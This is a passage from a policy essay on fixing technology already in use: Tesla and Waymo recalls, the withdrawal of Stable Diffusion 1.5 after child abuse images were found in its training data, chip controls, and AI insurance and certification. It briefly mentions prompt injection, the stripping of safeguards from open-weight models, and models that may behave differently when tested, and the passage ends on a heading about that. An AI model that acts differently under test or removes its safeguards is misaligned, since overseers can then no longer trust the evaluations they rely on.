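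NHTSA has resolved some other cases. In June 2026 it closed an investigation into power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after an over-the-air recall and a fall in owners' complaints, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* (2026). Drivers notice when the steering becomes heavy, so a fall in complaints is fairly good evidence that the remedy worked. Complaints are weaker evidence about an Autopilot remedy, because few drivers will complain that Autopilot let them look away for too long. NHTSA also closed an investigation into Tesla's remote driving feature, but it did so because the incidents had been infrequent and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

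Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which still needs a driver's supervision. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that system in March 2026, after crashes in which it did not detect in time that its cameras could not see properly. Tesla had been developing an update to improve this detection. NHTSA (2026) wanted to know whether the update worked and which cars were compatible with it, so even an over-the-air remedy may not reach every car.

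### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo seems to have the easiest possible retrofit, because its cars have no human driver to misuse the system and the company owns and maintains them. Its software update for driving around school buses reached every affected car in under two weeks.

Nevertheless, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

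Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, but this does not show that the update made things worse or had no effect, because NHTSA had probably collected incidents for many more months after the update than before it. The public version of the filing also hides the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. Still, some cars passed school buses after the whole fleet had received the update.

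### Construction zones and the freeway halt

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes has lasted longer. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided on a recall.

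The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Federal recall rules did not require Waymo to prove to NHTSA first that the remedy worked.

According to the recall documents, eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If no cars did this over the summer, the June update would have seemed to work for three months. Soon afterwards, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

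California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". In response, Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

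The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's signal before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the related software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

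Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It calculates that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis because of the halt may be less safe, but the lower crash rate does not protect road workers in closed lanes.

Halting freeway trips is a crude measure, but a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so nobody has to test whether it recognises one. The interim remedy in Waymo's flood recall was less certain to work. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, it kept cars away from conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, which works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be.

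A fleet operator can withdraw a function like this because it decides where its cars go. Waymo could also accept the loss, since it could still carry passengers on city streets. Tesla presumably could have switched off Autosteer remotely, since its update can suspend individual drivers' access to it. But that would have taken the feature away from about two million owners, including those who used it carefully. Developers of open-weight models cannot remotely switch off a function in copies that other people run.

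### Updates that bring new faults

An update can also introduce a fault to many cars at once. In October 2021 Tesla sent drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving a new version that could make a car brake suddenly when there was nothing to hit. Tesla used the same network to withdraw the version within about a day, and filed recall 21V-846 for 11,704 cars. An electrician's mistake affects one house, but someone has to go back to fix it.

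Fixing one behaviour can also make another worse. Waymo traced part of its construction-zone defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might drive between the cones to avoid one. The June update changed those priorities. Engineers making such a change have to check that the car still avoids the other hazards, and a test that covers only construction zones would not show whether it does.

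Later updates can alter a remedy that regulators have started to assess. One of the five parts of Tesla's recall remedy was a set of stricter checks on drivers who had just switched on Autopilot, and Tesla later changed how sensitive those checks were. NHTSA asked why and what effect the change had. It also asked about two other updates because Tesla had released them outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed crashes in lanes where traffic has to turn. A car's software may therefore have changed several times before investigators finish testing the version the recall installed.

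## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the withdrawal of downloadable models

Waymo can change the software in every car it owns, but a developer that has let people download an AI model can only stop offering new copies. In August 2024 Runway, a New York AI company, stopped offering Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data had been linked to child sexual abuse images. By 7 September another account had put a copy on the same website, and within months people and automated programs were downloading that copy more than three million times a month.

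### The dataset behind the model

An image generator learns to turn written descriptions into pictures by training on captioned images. Stable Diffusion's developers took theirs from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion web links with captions, published by the non-profit research organisation LAION. The list contained no images, so anyone training a model had to download them from the web.

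*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. The search mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view them (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023).

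LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It later complained that it had learned of the findings only that day, from journalists, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or even months. An earlier warning might have let LAION act sooner.

LAION released a cleaned version of the list on 30 August 2024. It had checked the old list against more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported (LAION, 2024). Many of these links were probably dead by then. The new list has about 5.5 billion entries, partly because LAION also removed millions of others that its filters had marked as suspicious.

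LAION also offered a way to repair old copies of the list. A laboratory can compare its copy with the new version and delete every entry missing from the new one. The comparison does not reveal which links led to abuse images, because tens of millions of harmless entries were removed too. This retrofit is easy, but LAION could only urge people to do it, and there appears to be no count of how many did. The child safety charity Thorn found what looked like a leftover copy on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disabled access after Thorn reported it, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024).

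Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it, because deleting a link does not undo the adjustments that training made to a model's numbers. The Stanford report therefore recommended that developers retire generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thorn wanted hosting sites to remove such models until they were rebuilt without the illegal images. It called cleaner training data necessary but not sufficient, because a model can combine things it learned separately.

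### Who took the model down

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, building on work with a research group at a Munich university. Stability AI supplied the computing power, and Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped to fund the dataset. As with aluminium wiring, each party could easily say that another was responsible. Stability AI stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5.

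In the summer of 2024 two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked the companies why the model was still available. They describe the responses in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face did not answer directly but recommended Safe Stable Diffusion, an alternative that suppresses inappropriate images but that users had to choose for themselves.

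The model disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the Stanford report. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not taken the model down. Runway removed it, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, and called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Harris and Willner thought their questions had prompted the removal, and the timing supports this. No court or regulator is reported to have ordered it.

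Runway's decision covered only its own page. The model was still available on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. Civitai said it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

### Copies and descendants

Hugging Face recorded more than six million downloads of the model in the month before Runway removed it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) still reported over three million a month several months after the removal, which must refer to a copy. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million for the main copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Monthly downloads from the most popular page had therefore fallen by at least 60 percent since the removal. Some of that decline probably came from people moving to newer generators.

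Download counts can overstate the number of users because some programs fetch the same model repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by counting each user at most once a day for each model. Among models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for 2.4 percent of downloads and an archive copy for another 1.1 percent. Together they exceeded DeepSeek-R1, which had the largest share of any single entry at 2.8 percent. The model dated from 2022, but the study counted the copies as new because their pages were new. Software set to use Runway's old page would have stopped finding the model, so somebody must have pointed at least some of that software to a copy.

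People had also built other models from it. Further training on a smaller set of pictures can give a generator a new style or subject. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study that found over 100,000 such variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. They themselves counted almost 35,000 variants, of Stable Diffusion and other models, that produce likenesses of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these nearly 15 million times.

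Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. Of the 22,135 that named the model they were built from, 4,812 came from the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. About 41 percent of all the models were copies that one site had taken from another, and about 12 percent were still available after the original site had banned them. These figures do not show how many models are illegal, because these purposes include copying cartoon characters and making lawful adult images. The researchers also counted each version and copy as a separate model.

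Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer built in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that current protections against such tampering are insufficient. Some providers of hosted models let customers train them further, which can also weaken safeguards, but those providers can end the service. Thorn doubted that more care by Stable Diffusion's developers would have achieved much unless the hobbyists who later modified the model had been just as careful.

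Nobody knows how many copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 exist, so nobody can calculate a completion rate for its withdrawal. The withdrawal removed none of the copies already on users' machines. The European deadline of August 2027 for older general-purpose models does not reach such copies either, because it binds only providers.

### Hosting sites, businesses and app stores

Hosting sites can still make a harmful model harder to find. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse images and removing roughly five to ten models a month. But when one site tightens its rules, models can move to another. Civitai introduced stricter rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day an archive with no published content policy added a large batch of Civitai's models. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share information about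 banned models.

Businesses that run models for paying customers are easier to reach than private users because they have bank accounts, addresses and a business to lose. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering 3,930 of the models in their study over the internet. If both stopped, customers without suitable computers would lose an easy way to use those models. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites that made fake nude images of women and girls. Such a suit can close a service even if it runs on a model that nobody can withdraw.

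A business may deny using a prohibited model. *CSF* (2026) describes a way to test which family of models an image service comes from using only its outputs. The test looks for the family rather than the exact version because licence restrictions usually cover modified models too. Closely related families are hard to tell apart. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, for example, have nearly identical designs and overlapping training data. Even with a reliable test, an investigator would first have to suspect the service.

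Harris and Willner also want app stores to remove apps that make fake nudes, search engines to stop listing them and payment companies to refuse their business. These measures would mostly affect casual users, because someone who already has the model can run it without any of these companies. Cloud providers could also refuse to run certain models, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a personal computer. Of all these parties, only a business that runs the model can correct or switch off a copy in use, and it can do so only for its own copy.

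### Controls in new AI chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would put controls into the chips that run AI. One design he discusses adds a tamper-resistant unit that can check how a chip is being used and enforce rules. He suggests starting with three rules: chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only as registered copies, and chips would have to check in periodically or lose some of their abilities. Chips without an internet connection could use licences that expire unless renewed.

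Manufacturers might be able to add some of these controls to existing chips, but the full version would need new chips. Gomes accepts that older chips would keep working outside the system for years. He expects their share to shrink as controlled chips enter use, and compares this to the phasing out of leaded petrol. Few companies would need to cooperate at first, because Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips and TSMC makes them.

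How fast the share shrinks depends on how long old chips last. In an invented example, a country has one million uncontrolled AI chips when the rule begins and adds 200,000 controlled ones every year. The old chips go out of use at a steady rate, and all the new ones stay in use for the first five years.

| Time until the last old chip retires | Uncontrolled chips after five years | Share of all chips |
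|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0 | 0% |
| Ten years | 500,000 | 33% |
| Never | 1,000,000 | 50% |

In the last row, the uncontrolled share halves although every old chip still works. The share can fall just because the total number of chips grows, so the number of uncontrolled chips better measures how much remains outside the controls. Smuggling would add another 50,000 uncontrolled chips after five years if one new chip in twenty reached buyers without working controls. American prosecutors have already broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

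Owners may also keep old chips longer if new ones come with restrictions, as happened with American power stations. Old chips can also become more useful over time. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years, while hardware costs fell about 30 percent a year. Most of the saving must therefore have come from other sources, such as smaller and better models, which can also run on old chips.

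The proposal makes more sense for large projects than for small ones. If training a leading model in the invented country takes 100,000 chips in one place, a developer would struggle to gather enough unnoticed, even with 500,000 uncontrolled chips left. Someone who wants to run an old image generator needs only one chip. Gomes's three rules would not stop that person anyway, because they focus on large training runs and the most capable models.

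### The case for models that nobody can switch off

The strongest argument for openness in this case is that Stanford could find the illegal images because LAION had published LAION-5B. Outsiders cannot check training data that a company keeps secret. LAION argues that open datasets become safer when anybody can inspect them. But a model can have open weights and secret training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Researchers can test an open-weight model directly, but they often cannot search its training data for illegal images.

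Users can also repair or adapt an open-weight model without waiting for its developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that works on a phone with no signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software. Its examples show why local control is useful, but users who can repair a model don't have to, and people who want abusive images have no reason to add safeguards.

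A company that can withdraw a model from everyone can also do so for bad reasons, or go bankrupt. When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, artists and researchers who had saved a copy could carry on with their work. Gomes worries most about countries that depend on foreign providers. He cites a study that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. For a hospital or ministry elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only one that a foreign company cannot cut off. That independence also prevents a recall, so a government cannot make downloaded models recallable without removing this protection. Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

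### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, which are available only as hosted models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many tests and found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

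The gap is wider for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months that summer (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

If these gaps persist, a regulator that makes a provider restrict a dangerous ability in a new hosted model may have only three to seven months before people can download a model with similar abilities. More time than that passed between Stanford's report and Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Test scores imperfectly measure what a model can do in practice, so the delay for any particular danger could be longer or shorter.

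Developers can also build better safeguards into newer models, and users who want better pictures may switch to them. People who prefer an old model because it has few safeguards don't have that reason to switch. According to Thorn, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders making child abuse images in late 2024, two years after its release.

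## Insurers' exclusions and safety standards for AI

A developer cannot recall a downloaded model, but an insurer can stop covering a business that uses one, usually at the next annual renewal. During 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. A few start-ups instead offered insurance to companies whose AI passes a set of tests. The start-ups' approach is closer to what insurers did with sprinklers in the New England mills, because an exclusion removes cover without giving the customer a way to regain it.

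### The end of silent cover

Insurers wrote most standard business policies before generative AI was in common use, so the wording neither mentions nor excludes AI. If a shop's chatbot writes an advertisement that libels a competitor, a policy that covers libel pays just as it would for a human copywriter. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Customers benefit from the cover, but insurers are left with a risk they never priced. Insurers had the same problem with hacking twenty years ago, so they excluded it from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

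The new exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. General liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. ISO published a set of optional AI forms in July 2025 and introduced them in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a description of three of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company. The claims in the last column are invented.

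| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved | A claim it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer burns a hand following a chatbot's instructions |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work | A shelf designed with AI collapses a year after installation |

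Trades Coverage, a broker, counted 4,078 filings of these forms with state regulators by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Nobody seems to have counted the insurers that use the forms, but the number must be far smaller, since one insurer that files two forms in 40 states could account for 80 filings. A filing also allows an insurer to use a form but does not require it to. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expected adoption to follow soon. In September most insurers were still silent on AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

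### What "arising out of" might include

The broadest form excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI exclusion applies. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how many bolts a balcony needs, an engineer checks and approves the answer, and the balcony later falls because the bolts were rusty. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies because AI helped design the balcony, and the builder could reply that AI had nothing to do with the rust. American courts generally read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them, which could help the builder. The insurer would also have to find out that someone had used a chatbot, and a builder who knows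 about the exclusion may choose not to keep a record of using one.

The definition of generative AI is another likely source of disputes. According to Lyons, the term means a machine-based system trained on data that can create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits that definition. Lyons's example of a costly AI failure is a camera system that passes thousands of defective products on a production line, and a "pass" is much less clearly a response. The same dispute could arise over the score a hiring filter gives an applicant.

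Exclusions can reach AI already in use faster than most safety rules, because an insurer can add one to every policy within about a year. But they leave the AI unchanged. A business that knows it has lost its cover has more reason to be careful, since it will pay for its own mistakes. However, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers warns in Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) that companies may discover the gap only after a claim. If the business then cannot pay, the injured person bears the loss.

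### Insurance tied to tests

Some insurers sell policies written for AI. Armilla, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, covers losses from model errors and from "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes make. But according to Rosanes, in August no admitted insurance product (one sold under state licensing rules) replaced the coverage that the ISO forms remove. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber risks, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance.

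The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), another start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard. It launched the standard, AIUC-1, in 2025 for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, such as taking a customer's call and booking an appointment. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser describes the standard's controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society. They address dangers such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

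An applicant compares its agent with the standard's 51 requirements and corrects whatever falls short. AIUC then runs technical tests, and an auditor chosen by the applicant collects evidence and writes the report. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Plushcap's *What is AIUC-1 certification*, a summary of a guide by the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter. If the vendor hosts the agent, the fixes it makes to pass these tests also improve the service for existing customers, so certification can retrofit agents already in use. Underwriters Laboratories' early labels, by contrast, applied only to new goods.

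ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, or about 417 per category. If an agent mishandled one call in 1,000, a test of 417 ordinary calls would miss the fault about two times in three. ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use. If each took one call a day, about 3,000 people would encounter the fault daily. AIUC's tests should find faults faster than ordinary calls do, because they imitate known failures and attacks.

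Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. He compares it to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, inflated their ratings of securities whose issuers paid them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. How well that protects buyers depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs credited the certificate with allowing "leading insurers" to provide the cover, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk. Those insurers, however, have their own reason to check AIUC's work.

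In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs a widely used audit of technology suppliers, joined AIUC to offer a certification of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership could answer part of Zeltser's criticism if the AICPA can discipline a lenient auditor.

No total number of certified companies appears to have been published, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists certified companies in a public register. Besides ElevenLabs, they include the customer service company Intercom, the automation company UiPath (IT Brief UK), and the audit software company Fieldguide (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). One vendor's certificate may matter to thousands of its customers, but certification is voluntary, and vendors with the worst agents have the least reason to apply.

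### Underwriters Laboratories' successor

UL Solutions, which inherited Underwriters Laboratories' testing business, certifies AI products. On 31 October 2025 it published its requirements, UL 3115, as an outline of investigation, a document it uses while formal standards are still in development. The requirements apply to machinery and devices containing AI, including circuit breakers, and to software such as customer service chatbots.

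According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, the company and the applicant first agree on the product's purpose and which of its functions use AI. Assessors then look at the controls that let a person override the product, the applicant's management of risk and quality, and the evidence from design and testing. They also consider technical reliability, bias, privacy, and how the applicant will manage the product over its life. A successful product may carry the UL mark. Much of this seems to be a review of the applicant's evidence, whereas the laboratory's engineers in the 1910s tested samples themselves, sometimes until the samples broke.

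UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March. One went to Qcells software that forecasts a data centre's energy supply and demand, and the other to Omniconn's system for running buildings. Both products have a defined job, so an assessor can specify what safe operation means more easily for them than for a chatbot that answers any question. Two certificates provide almost no information about the AI already in use, but the laboratory also started small with electrical goods.

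### The argument from electricity

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers can do for AI what they did for electricity, and cite Underwriters Laboratories as an example. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout later joined it. Insurers profit by selling cover to more customers and paying fewer claims, so they have reasons to welcome a new technology and to make it safer. The three expect AI vendors to adopt safeguards because corporate customers want vendors to be insured and insurers will insist on the safeguards.

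The electrical precedent is much better evidence that insurers can make new products safer than that they can make old wiring safer. Their influence also depended on conditions that may not hold for AI: they had many fires to study, the fires were mostly separate events, and owners who lost their cover had few alternatives.

Cyber insurance is a more recent test of the same idea. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would discover which precautions worked and reward customers for taking them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to make computers more secure. They expect the same result from AI insurance.

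### Too few losses to learn from

Cyber insurers began by covering data breaches because state laws required companies to report them. Companies did not disclose many other attacks, so insurers could not tell how often these happened or what they cost. Records of past attacks were also a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

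AI losses are often hard to observe. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company whose computers were attacked may never learn that the attacker used AI. They make an exception for driverless cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. By contrast, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI filter may never learn of the mistake.

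Trout replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), which reports research he completed before he joined AIUC. He argues that every new risk lacks a loss record at first, and that AI is unusually cheap to test deliberately, whereas nobody can stage a reactor accident. Even without staged accidents, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious nuclear incident would occur about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years.

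The nuclear case shows that insurers can price a danger with very little data. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, while an AI product may run on a different model next year. Deliberate testing can partly keep up with these changes, if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers.

Insurers must also be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Cyber insurers mostly rely on questionnaires, which ask, for example, whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone. A company can truthfully answer yes and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. If two similar firms each pay a $50,000 premium and one spends $30,000 on better security, its premium doesn't fall.

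Trout says this has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits cyber insurers with making that precaution common. Trout adds that even crude premiums can restrain risk, because a company that uses more AI has to pay more. These points fairly correct the bleakest view of cyber insurance. He also cites the industry's profitability, but that shows only that insurers charge enough, and Schwarcz and Wolff never denied that crude pricing could keep insurers solvent.

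Both sides agree that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to reduce a customer's legal exposure than to reduce the harm itself. After a cyberattack, an insurer's lawyers may stop investigators from recording what went wrong, in case a plaintiff gets the report. Atkinson's company kept the records, so he could work out that broken lanterns caused fires. Both sides therefore favour laws that make AI companies disclose more.

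### One model behind many claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the chance that it will have to pay more than $20 million in any year is below 1 in 500.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that affects them all at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It has an 82 percent chance of going twenty years without a claim, so it could easily conclude that the risk was small and cut its premiums.

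Real customers fall between these extremes, but a few companies supply the models that most AI products use. Cyber insurers already have this problem because their customers share operating systems and cloud services. Many responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and limiting how much cover they sell. Atkinson's company could avoid crowded city districts, but an AI insurer may not be able to tell which customers rely on the same model through several layers of suppliers.

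Trout accepts that pooling does not work well for rare catastrophes. He wants insurers to cover them anyway, because a company facing a huge loss has a strong reason to inspect its customers. He proposes a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, like the one that covers some of the risks of American nuclear plants. The members would pay premiums based on their risk and press one another to be careful. A mutual of model developers could get them to fix a fault in a hosted model for everyone, but it would have much less influence over people running downloaded models. It would also have few members to share a loss. If they could not pay, the government might have to, as it did for part of the terrorism insurance market after insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 2001.

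### Whether insurers can refuse

Early fire insurers set prices together, which made their wiring rules hard to avoid. Cyber insurers compete with each other, and Schwarcz and Wolff describe brokers and customers pressing them to keep assessments light. An AI insurer that demands thorough tests may lose customers to one that only sends a questionnaire, or to one whose policy still doesn't mention AI. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but does not let them organise a boycott.

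Standard exclusion forms could weaken this competition if most insurers adopt them, because businesses would have fewer silent policies to choose from. A business might then accept testing to get a dedicated AI policy. That is probably the best route from today's exclusions to safer AI, but it depends on someone offering such a policy at a price ordinary firms will pay.

Large companies can operate without outside insurance. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for the lawsuits against them, yet both continue to release models. Google and Microsoft insure themselves through subsidiaries. A subsidiary can set money aside, but it can hardly refuse to insure its parent company.

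### Who needs the cover

Lenders made mill owners buy fire insurance. For AI vendors, the pressure to insure comes mostly from corporate customers who want proof that somebody will pay if an agent makes an expensive mistake. A vendor without that proof may lose a contract with a bank. The haulage company with the hiring filter has no customers asking for such proof, so it has little reason to buy AI insurance unless it fears a lawsuit.

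How much AI companies fear liability depends on the law. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance would probably not make AI companies bear the cost of their harms unless the companies were also liable for them. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. California's 2025 law on advanced AI focuses on reporting and caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Lawsuits under older laws, including lawsuits over chatbots, may still create more demand for insurance than lawmakers in either place have.

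Trout's best example of liability improving safety is industrial injury. American states made employers pay for workers' injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though insurers were only partly responsible because other things also improved in those years. The law did make clear who would pay, whereas with AI, the provider, the deployer and the person who wrote the prompt can still blame one another.

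### A certificate after the model changes

AI products change while people use them, whereas a lamp socket labelled in 1923 stayed the same until it wore out. If a vendor updates its agent every month and AIUC tests it every quarter, customers may use two out of every three versions without a technical retest. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and check which model version the audit covered.

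More frequent tests would help with updates but would do less when customers give an agent a new job. A voice agent that AIUC tested for booking appointments might be safe until a clinic lets it answer questions about medicines. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit, including which tools and data the audit covers. A certificate for "the agent" that omits these details may not apply to anything the customer uses.

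A useful certificate would name the model version, the tools and the permitted uses, and lapse when any of them changed substantially. An insurer could enforce this by making its cover lapse too. But the rule would have to allow small corrections, or vendors would have a reason to delay security fixes.

### Models that recognise a test

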